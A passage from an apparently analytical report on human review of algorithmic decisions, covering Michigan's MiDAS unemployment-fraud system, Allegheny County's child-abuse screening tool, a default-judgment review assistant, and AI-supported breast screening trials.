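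The court records make the 86% figure hard to believe. The district court found that staff who decided fraud cases used the same logic trees as the program. Those rules required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply. Employees' names appear beside every step but one in the file of one plaintiff, Michelle Davison. The post office returned a notice the agency had sent her, and she later phoned with a new address. The agency did not send the questionnaire again, and two weeks after her call it issued another fraud finding. She won a late appeal in 2017.

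Other files show that "staff involvement" could be minimal. An employee typed in the answers that another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, had given on a paper form two years earlier, and about four hours later MiDAS closed his cases automatically. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of a third plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, but the log shows MiDAS moving it through the final stages within seconds, outside office hours.

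CSG had recommended a stronger role for humans, with MiDAS only suggesting decisions and examiners reviewing them. Even under that design, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the program but not to agree with it. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. Given how many of the later fraud findings were overturned, that reluctance may have been one of the agency's better safeguards.

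The bigger problem was the information investigators had to work with. The 72% of reversals that came from averaged wages were all in cases with staff involvement. These made up about 4,950 findings, a third of all those the agency had rechecked by May. Michigan's staff repeated the program's error, as a caseworker would if she checked Marta's claim only against the outdated tax register. Without those cases, the reversal rate falls from 47.5% to about 20%. A rule against averaging wages might therefore have prevented more wrongful findings than the investigators did.

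People found errors when they had evidence that MiDAS lacked. In the May report, 15% of the reversals came from contacting the claimant and learning something new, and another 7.5% from information that reached the agency after the original decision. Judges hearing appeals noticed the same problem as early as spring 2014, according to a Detroit Free Press investigation republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. One man had faxed his form to the agency, which stored it in a document system that MiDAS could not read. MiDAS issued a fraud finding against him, which a judge reversed.

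Because 85% of the program's own findings were indefensible, almost any reviewer free to disagree would have passed the break-even test, so it is hard to justify leaving humans out on grounds of accuracy. We don't know how much Michigan's investigators helped. The reversals support having an investigator phone the claimant or the employer, but offer much less support for having one reread the program's file and apply the program's rules.

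### Who answered for it

The 4,955 cases resolved on appeal were about 7% of all fraud findings. Appealing did not always stop the agency from collecting. In December 2014 it demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, who protested on time. *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court decision, reports that the state's hearing office then sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. That September the agency accepted that he had been eligible all along and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money. Appeals were also slow. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

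When the agency returned fraud decisions to its staff that August, it was already facing a federal lawsuit, and the US Department of Labor had warned that the automatic findings were unlawful. The agency denied that the warning prompted the change. It settled the lawsuit in February 2017. Under the terms reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), trained staff would keep making the decisions, employers' wage records would have to show which week the wages belonged to, and the agency would not collect while an appeal was pending. The rule on wages addressed the error that staff had been repeating. Michigan also passed a law against fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

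Disputes continued when staff made the decisions. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions that came before them. That figure covers more than fraud and may include some decisions from the MiDAS period, so it can't be used as an error rate for staff decisions on fraud.

The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Its fund for penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget.

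Compensation took longer. Bauserman and others sued the agency in 2015, and in July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people had joined the case, and their lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that each would receive more than they had lost. The great majority of the people accused got nothing, because the settlement covered only those whom the agency had forced to pay, or whose tax refunds it had taken, without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). The Supreme Court had also excluded one of the original plaintiffs for filing more than six months after his loss.

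The legislature supplied the $20 million, according to *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022), published by the business association SBAM. The state therefore paid for the settlement, and neither the officials nor the contractors contributed.

Cahoo and the other plaintiffs in the federal case tried to hold individuals responsible by suing Sharon Moffett-Massey, who had run the agency from April 2014, and her adviser Stephen Geskey. Moffett-Massey argued that she had not approved the questionnaires, although her name appeared on them under "authorized by". Geskey had repeatedly advised against using the logic trees to find fraud. He had also led the group responsible for reviewing the questionnaires, but he said that others had already developed them. In June 2023 the appeals court ruled 2–1 that both were immune from the claim. The majority called MiDAS "difficult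 to defend as a matter of policy", but no earlier case had clearly established that such questionnaires were unlawful when people could appeal before the agency took any money, as the four remaining plaintiffs could.

FAST and CSG argued that they had only carried out the agency's instructions. In 2022, the district court refused to drop them from the case, and the claims against them were still pending when the appeals court ruled.

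Rachael Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, writes in *Automated Stategraft* (2024) that the agency treated a fraud finding as final if the person had missed the 30-day deadline, even when the letter had never reached them. The agency was still taking money from some of these people's wages almost nine years after it had switched off the automatic findings.

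## A child-abuse hotline: humans decide with the software's score in view

Since August 2016, staff at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate a family. They also have information that the software lacks, because they have heard the call, whereas Michigan's investigators mostly worked from the same records and rules as the program. In the tool's first year, a technical fault made some scores wrong, which allowed researchers to check how often staff followed them.

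### The screener's decision

A call screener takes down the report of suspected abuse or neglect, checks it against official records and adds anyone else in the household. She then either "screens in" the referral, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screens it out", which ends the matter without an investigation. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which runs the hotline, reports more than 80 of these decisions a day.

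The law requires the county to investigate the most serious allegations, such as bodily injury and sexual abuse. These made up 21% of referrals in 2017, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Screeners decide whether to investigate the rest, which include allegations of neglect, truancy and parents' substance use, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024).

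Before the county had the tool, screeners had to pick out what mattered from hundreds of pieces of data about each family. The department says screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away one in four of the highest-risk cases. It apparently used the tool's own method to rank the cases by risk.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. Its original version used two statistical models. One estimated the chance that a court would remove the child from the home within two years, and the other the chance that someone would report the child again. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the household. In an example from the department's methodology paper, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), the older of two children scores 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, the younger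 scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. She cannot tell from that score that it refers to a new report rather than a removal. The department later dropped the model for new reports, partly because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

For most referrals, the screener could ignore the score without asking anyone. But if any child scored 18 or more for risk of removal from the home, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The label was misleading, since investigation was only the default. Staff followed that default in 61% of these cases between December 2016 and November 2018.

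### What screeners did with wrong scores

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the fault in the software's scores. Some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so parts of a family's history could be missing from the calculation. Most of the scores shown to screeners were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated each score and compared the screeners' decisions with both the displayed and recalculated scores. They excluded referrals that the county had to investigate, those without a score and those about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

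The screeners clearly used the tool, because they chose different referrals to investigate after it was introduced. They investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after, probably because the county investigates as many as it has the resources to. But among referrals that qualified as mandatory under the recalculated scores, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also departed from the score more often when it was wrong. They screened in 66% of all referrals that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low, they screened in high-risk referrals about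 as often as when the mandatory label appeared.

Investigators' findings support those choices. They don't see the score, so it could not influence them directly. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The screeners were worse at recognising scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they treated referrals with inflated scores much like those with correct scores. That may be a reasonable bias in child protection, where a needless visit usually does less harm than a missed case of abuse, but it means a wrong score could result in an investigator visiting a family.

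In the terms of the worked example, the screeners had a catch rate of 43% for mistaken labels and a false override rate below 34% for correct ones. Those figures would be very poor for someone checking benefit claims, but at the hotline, following a correct score can be the wrong decision. A family with a long history gets a high score even if the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse, or if an investigator visited last month. The screener is right to override the label in such a case, so we can't use the break-even rule to judge whether her overrides did more good than harm.

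The researchers also did not assign wrong scores at random, which would have been unethical. They compared the screeners' decisions with the score the tool should have displayed, which is itself only a prediction. This comparison may slightly favour the screeners, because the records changed as cases developed, for example when the county identified a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation added damaging information, the recalculated score would rise for the families that screeners had chosen to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the faulty queries did.

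Screeners seem to have compensated for the fault without discovering it, probably because they could still open the original records, where the missing history was intact, and had learned to read them before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have spotted the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, but might also have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the originals. They also doubt that staff who start after the tool's arrival would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a follow-up on the same fault, found that senior screeners investigated more often than junior and temporary ones when the referral and the displayed score were similar, though this does not necessarily mean that their judgment was better.

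It is harder to tell whether the hotline as a whole made fewer mistakes. After the hotline began using the tool, the share of investigations that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%, which suggests fewer wasted visits. But that figure leaves out the children whom screeners turned away, and the county most wants to avoid mistakes about them.

### An experiment where adjustments made things worse

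Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, got a much less encouraging result in an online experiment with 292 people, more than half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants had to guess the percentile that real American high-school students had reached in a national maths test, meaning the percentage of test-takers who did worse. For each student they saw nine facts, including family background, favourite subject and career hopes.

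Participants could get a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person who had done the task earlier. The researchers selected the two sources so that their recommendations almost never differed by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to accept the recommendation from the source they chose. The other group saw the recommendation already filled in and could change it. Participants did not learn during the experiment how accurate the predictions were, but they earned more if a randomly chosen prediction was close.

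In the group that had to accept the recommendation, participants chose the model 66% of the time. Letting participants adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points. An organisation that wants its staff to accept a new system therefore has a reason to let them change its output, regardless of the effect on accuracy.

Sele and Chugunova measured accuracy as the distance between the submitted prediction and the student's true percentile. The average error was 17.4 percentiles in the group that couldn't adjust the recommendations and 18.0 in the group that could. Participants who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them and were slightly less accurate.

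Participants also adjusted the more accurate recommendations slightly more often than the least accurate ones. They changed 64% of the former but only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. When they changed one of the worst, they moved it by less. They also made smaller changes to the model's recommendations than to the other person's, a sign of automation bias, since the two sets of recommendations were practically identical. But they neglected the largest errors from both sources.

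Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an "emergency brake", which is true of their experiment, but the task gave the monitors almost no way to succeed. The model used the same nine facts about each student that participants saw. Its 30-percentile errors probably came mostly from students who had done far better or worse than those facts would suggest, and participants couldn't tell from the facts which students these were. A hotline screener is in a different position because they can weigh a low score against an alarming call.

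### An assistant that cites its evidence

U.S. courts review millions of default judgments a year, in which the plaintiff wins because the defendant never responded. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases. The court's review is therefore often the only check on the creditor's claim. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen requirements.

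The researchers rechecked 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found many missed errors. In 4% of the cases, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, a different problem should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have had to fix before getting the judgment.

The researchers built an assistant that takes each legal requirement in turn. It finds the relevant pages in the case file and extracts quotations and tables. The software then checks that these appear in the file, and a language model uses them to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation. The reviewer can click through to the highlighted passage on the original page before she decides.

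To test it, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen half worked with the assistant, and the rest worked without it. Three other people independently reviewed each case, and the majority's answer was treated as correct.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
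|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and debt not too old | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On average, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and the time per requirement fell by 25.9%, from roughly 49 seconds to 37. Accuracy rose most where a reviewer has to search many pages for a particular fact. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but those differences were too small to rule out chance.

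Most of the 5.3-point improvement came from fewer false alarms, so it is a poor measure of how many more debtors the assistant would protect. Eleven of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect serious enough to block the judgment. Students alone caught eight of these and students with the assistant caught nine, while the share of sound cases rejected for such defects fell from 18% to 9%. Defendants benefited most clearly when a claim sought more money than the original complaint had. Students with the assistant caught 17 of these 18 claims, compared with 11 for students alone, but they caught one fewer wrong address.

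The court's attorneys may also benefit more or less than the students did. They have more experience but less than half as much time, and they seem much more willing to approve requests. In a sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had defects that should have blocked them. The students used the assistant for only one session. They caught most of its mistakes, but some accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, and such errors could become more common as people get used to the tool.

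### What could explain the difference

The best-supported explanation is that the hotline screeners had information the software lacked. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose a screener reads that a family has had five earlier reports, then sees a high score based largely on those reports. If she treats the score as fresh evidence, she counts the reports twice, a mistake the paper calls correlation neglect. When the human and the software share most of their information, a person who makes this mistake stops being useful as soon as the software is more accurate than she is. When they share less, the software has to be better by some margin before it should decide alone. A person who combined her own information with the score perfectly would always add something. Sele and Chugunova's participants were close to the extreme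 case of complete overlap, because they had no facts of their own.

A field trial in Colorado offers stronger evidence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a child-protection agency that used a similar score from 1 to 20, based mainly on a family's history rather than the new allegation. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For 17 months, the teams could see the score only for randomly selected families. The researchers followed the 4,681 children in the trial through hospital records, which neither the workers nor the software had.

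Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, but the improvement in an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment meets it. The teams achieved this without investigating more families, either overall or among those with high scores. According to their notes, they talked more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers some of the effort of piecing together a family's past, which left them more attention for the new allegation, although they can't rule out that any reminder of the past would have helped.

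The trial had no group in which software decided alone, because state law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a rule that would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. Teams that could see the score did better than the simulated rule, even under assumptions that favoured the software, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial gives good evidence that seeing the score improved the workers' decisions, but weaker evidence that workers who see the score decide better than the software would alone.

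*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) suggests why such tools may sometimes change little. In transcripts of their discussions, caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to the past and missed the context, and they seldom changed their decision to match it. In Colorado, similar reasoning seems to have served children well. But caseworkers could give the same reasons for ignoring a score that was right, and a transcript can't show whether it was.

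Expertise probably matters as well. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four of the others used experts on tasks from their own field. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis likewise found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. But wrong mammogram suggestions misled even the experienced radiologists, and the law students improved although they were new to debt cases. Some of the apparent effect of expertise in these studies may come from motivation.

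It is less clear how much it helps to show evidence as well as a verdict. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier experiments had found that free-form explanations can make people trust wrong answers, while explanations that let people check the answer can reduce this misplaced trust. Their results fit the theory, since a student can verify a quoted payment date much faster than she can find it. However, every student with the assistant saw both the recommendation and the citations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of generally good advice. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger improvements over unaided humans when the AI gave explanations, but they treat this finding as exploratory. The hotline screeners coped with wrong scores even though the tool showed them no evidence.

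*AI Consilium* (2026) reports on a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors saw the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. In both cases, they made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, but not reliably better ones than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier review found that the result of combining a human with an AI also depends on which is better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in that review, the combination outperformed the human alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better, and did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in tasks where people chose between options, while creative tasks showed gains, and that the overall loss disappeared among the studies from 2022 and 2023. The newer analysis of generative AI found a loss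 again, so the improvement may not have lasted.

Going by those averages, the law students should have made the assistant's results worse, since it was more accurate than they were. They didn't, possibly because the two had different jobs. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when humans and AI split a task between them, even compared with the stronger partner alone. In Los Angeles the students checked what the software found. In Colorado the software summarised the past, and the social workers judged the present. The students in Zurich repeated the model's task with the same information. Whether the work was divided explains more of the pattern than expertise or citations do, but no experiment has varied this feature while keeping everything else the same.

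### Defaults and who answers for them

The hotline's rules have changed since the fault. By April 2024, a referral that scored 18 to 20 fell under a "high-risk protocol" if the household included a child under 16. A referral that scored 12 or less fell under a "low-risk protocol" if all the children were at least seven. In both, the screener sees the name of the protocol instead of a number, and the software preselects whether to investigate or close the case. Only a supervisor can override that decision. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says supervisors do so regularly.

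Defaults can discourage people from correcting errors even when they are free to do so. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which had 2,784 participants, people labelling data with an AI's help corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a Catalan system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Users see the system's assessment first, then click one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time.

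Allegheny's staff have overridden their default far more often. Depending on the study and the period, they overrode between a quarter and 39% of the high-risk labels in the tool's early years. That rate alone doesn't prove that they reviewed carefully, but they also overrode mistaken labels more often than correct ones, which is better evidence.

In interviews that the department summarises, some screeners still said they felt pushed to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. In the department's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), only half of the screeners surveyed were confident that the tool assessed risk accurately. Their main worry was that it ignored a family's current circumstances, such as services that were already helping.

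A stronger default would probably not help. A later version of the tool, with new policies around it, led staff to investigate more of the children under the high-risk protocol. Yet the share of investigated children whose families the county then accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). At least part of that fall may have had other causes, since the share also fell among referrals that the tool didn't affect. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills studied children with the top score whom workers had decided not to investigate. When workers couldn't see the score, the children they turned away later came to well above average harm, but when workers could see it, those they turned away fared close to the average, so a rule that forced an investigation would have added little.

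The department insists that people make the decisions. Formally, the supervisor who approves an override is responsible for it, and the department answers for its staff. But the default determines which decisions anyone has to defend. If a supervisor closes a high-risk referral and the child is later hurt, the file will show that she overruled the software. She can point to the protocol if she lets the default stand and an investigator upsets a family for no reason. Under the low-risk protocol, the default is to close the case, so supervisors have an incentive to close it.

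The county should therefore be accountable for the defaults, because it chose the thresholds and age limits and decided how hard the defaults should be to override. However, Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page for residents, says that calls with the highest scores "must be investigated", while the department's own evaluations describe a default that staff often reject. A family that reads the page might reasonably conclude that staff had no choice about investigating.

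Screeners can't take over that responsibility, because they can't explain the score. Interviews showed that they didn't know which data went into it or how much each item counted, and some reran the tool with slightly different details to work this out. A screener can tell a court what she heard on the phone and why it worried her, but only the department and the researchers who built the tool can explain why the score was 19. To its credit, the county disclosed the fault and let outsiders study it, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call uncommon.

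But disclosure to researchers doesn't give families a chance to object. Parents who face an investigation at least know that the county has made a decision about them. In the Colorado agency, families whom workers screened out often never learned they had been reported, so a child wrongly left at home had nobody to appeal on her behalf.

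## Breast screening: software decides how many radiologists look

Breast screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), but many are short of radiologists. Researchers have tried using software to pick the images that need a second reader, check a radiologist's verdict, replace one of the two readers, or act as a third. Because the task is the same in each case, these arrangements are easier to compare with one another than a benefits agency is with a hotline.

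### Two readers and a meeting

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme, in which two radiologists independently read four images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 had their images discussed at a consensus conference, 42 were recalled, 10 needed a biopsy and 6 had cancer. Most organised programmes in Europe follow a similar procedure, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*.

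*Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* reports that in Norway, 23% of the cancers found by screening had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists who read the mammograms. A single reader would probably have missed about half of those, or roughly one in nine of all the cancers found.

A false positive is a woman without cancer whom the programme recalls. An interval cancer is diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening, or within two years if there is no next one. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier images, while others grew later. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme does not recall. A specificity of 98.5% means 15 false positives per 1,000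 women, more than twice the number of cancers found.

### One reader or two

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested using software to decide how many radiologists read each woman's images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with software, and 105,915 women remained in the analysis. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026), a program called Transpara scored each woman's images from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, while two read those scored 10. The radiologists looked at the images unaided first, then again with the software's marks on suspicious spots.

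Every woman's images therefore had at least one human reader, whereas in the worked example the software alone decided any case that the routing rule didn't select. The number of readings fell by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.1, so about one woman in nine had a second reader.

| Result | Software chooses one or two readers | Always two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
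| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from the trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Lancet*, 2026). The detection rates come from an earlier analysis summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. Sánchez also reports that, among the first 80,033 women, 1.5% of each group had false-positive results.

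The trial was mainly designed to check that the interval-cancer rate would not rise by more than 20%. It met that limit, since the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial did not show that the rate fell. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count.

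The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Per 1,000 women, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers with the software, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. The other 1.2 were cancers that would otherwise have been found later, for example at the next screening, or that would never have caused trouble. We can't yet tell from the trial how many there were of each.

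MASAI also does not show that removing a reader is harmless in itself. Only one radiologist read most of the images, but the radiologists could see the software's marks, and the routing concentrated many of the cancers in a small group of images. That grouping alone may have helped, since the students in Epping and colleagues' experiment missed a smaller share of cancerous cells when such cells were more common.

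The software did not score every cancer as high-risk. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested Transpara on past Norwegian images. Version 1.7, the one used in MASAI, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single reader would have examined the rest, which included about one in eight screen-detected cancers and more than half of interval cancers. The result therefore depends heavily on that reader's skill. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

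### Software that checks the radiologist

Eisemann and colleagues studied a different arrangement, in which two radiologists still read every image. Their study, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, Vara MG, tagged about 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and ran what its makers call a safety net for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious.

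The safety net stays hidden while the radiologist reads the images. If she calls them suspicious, no warning appears, because the case is going to the consensus conference anyway. If she judges them normal, the software shows a warning and marks the area that triggered it. She then looks again, and if she changes her verdict, the case goes to the conference, which decides whether to recall the woman.

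Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough to trigger the safety net. Radiologists had already flagged many of them, so the software showed only 2,233 warnings. Radiologists changed their verdict after 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 warnings. A second radiologist also read the images and might have flagged some of these cancers anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues may be overstating slightly when they say the cancers would otherwise have been missed.

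This order follows the EDPS's advice that reviewers should record their own judgement before seeing the system's. The "normal" tag goes against that advice because radiologists see it before they open the images. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with the tag, 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a warning, and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may exploit automation bias and suggest that this helps prevent needless recalls.

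Reading the "normal" images still led to 1,905 recalls in the AI group, 20 of which found cancer. That is about 94 false alarms per cancer, compared with fewer than six across the whole study. A screening programme would consider a missed cancer worse than a needless recall, but it would have to consider it at least 94 times as bad to justify reading these images, even before counting the radiologists' time. If the two errors counted equally, reading the images would do more harm than good, much like reading the mostly correct grants at Marta's agency. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged images, the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls.

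With both radiologists reading as usual, the AI group had an adjusted detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% higher than the control group's 5.7. Adjusted recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. Before adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had more recalls, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4.

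The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software's viewer, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the new viewer and then switched to their old one for the rest, partly because the new viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images together. This left the control group with more of the suspicious cases. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan, reweighting the data to compare examinations with the same tag and the same set of readers.

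Reweighting can't correct for unrecorded reasons, such as a radiologist switching viewers because an image looked difficult. The researchers tested their method on a comparison where there should have been no effect. The estimated effect was close to zero, but the margin of error was more than ten percentage points either way. The AI group had significantly fewer of the most abnormal-looking invasive tumours, 0.6 per 1,000 against 0.8. This could be due to chance, a remaining difference between the groups, or readers passing some of these tumours too quickly.

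Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled the published studies and found that detection rose by an average of 22% in the non-randomised ones. The average rise was 13% in three trials that either randomised women or had humans and software read the same images, and the margin of error included no effect. They point out that confounding would produce this pattern. Confounding can't be the whole explanation, because MASAI, the only one of the three with randomised groups, found a larger increase than either average. The count of warnings and cancers is PRAIM's most convincing evidence, because it depends least on the comparison between groups.

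### Replacing a reader or adding one

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio St Göran's Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and a program made by Lunit each read the images of more than 55,000 women. If any of the three flagged a case, it went to a consensus discussion. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found. The table uses figures from Karolinska Institutet's *More cases of breast cancer can be found* (2023) and Healthcare in Europe.

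| Readers | Cancers found | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 | 1,379 |
| One radiologist and the software | 261 | 1,556 | 1,295 |
| The software alone | 246 | 861 | 615 |

Two radiologists and the software together found 269 cancers. One radiologist with the software found more cancers than the usual two radiologists, with fewer false alarms and half the reading time for radiologists. The hospital adopted this second arrangement in June 2023.

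Even in the row for the software alone, radiologists at the consensus discussion decided whom to recall. Without them, there would have been many more false alarms. This amounts to a strict form of routing, in which humans see only the images that the software flags. Fredrik Strand, who led the trial, says a radiologist must still judge the case before any recall.

Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, kept both radiologists and added the software Transpara. Among 15,356 German women, the two radiologists found 105 cancers and the software found ten more, an increase of 9.5%. The consensus conference had to discuss 2,264 cases instead of 1,403, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. For each extra cancer found, there were about 86 more discussions and 14 needless recalls. The researchers calculated that one radiologist and the software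 would have found about 110 cancers with 704 recalls. That is half of the third reader's benefit with a tenth of its extra recalls, though the improvement over two radiologists was too small to rule out chance.

An earlier study by Ng and colleagues, summarised by Lehnen and colleagues, reduced the extra work by sending images that only the software had flagged to a single radiologist instead of a full conference. Detection rose by 7%, and Eisemann and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were aggressive. In Lehnen's study, by contrast, all nine invasive cancers that only the software found were of a slow-growing type, and four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that is hard to treat. With such small numbers, it is unclear whether the software tends to find the cancers that matter most.

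A simulation with images from five screening services in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) also favours replacement. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's software replaced the second reader on past images, which cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran the software on new images at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. A programme that kept the old threshold would have sent a different share of women to the consensus conference than it had planned.

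### Discounting alarms and trusting silence

Radiologists and software do better together than either does alone, even though they mostly look at the same images. The best explanation for the hotline was that the screeners knew things the software didn't, but in breast screening the benefit seems to come from radiologists and software making different mistakes. In Lehnen's study, the software found ten cancers that both radiologists missed, and missed 13 that at least one radiologist found. A radiologist can also check a marked spot much faster than she can search four images for it, just as the law students could check a quoted payment date faster than they could find it.

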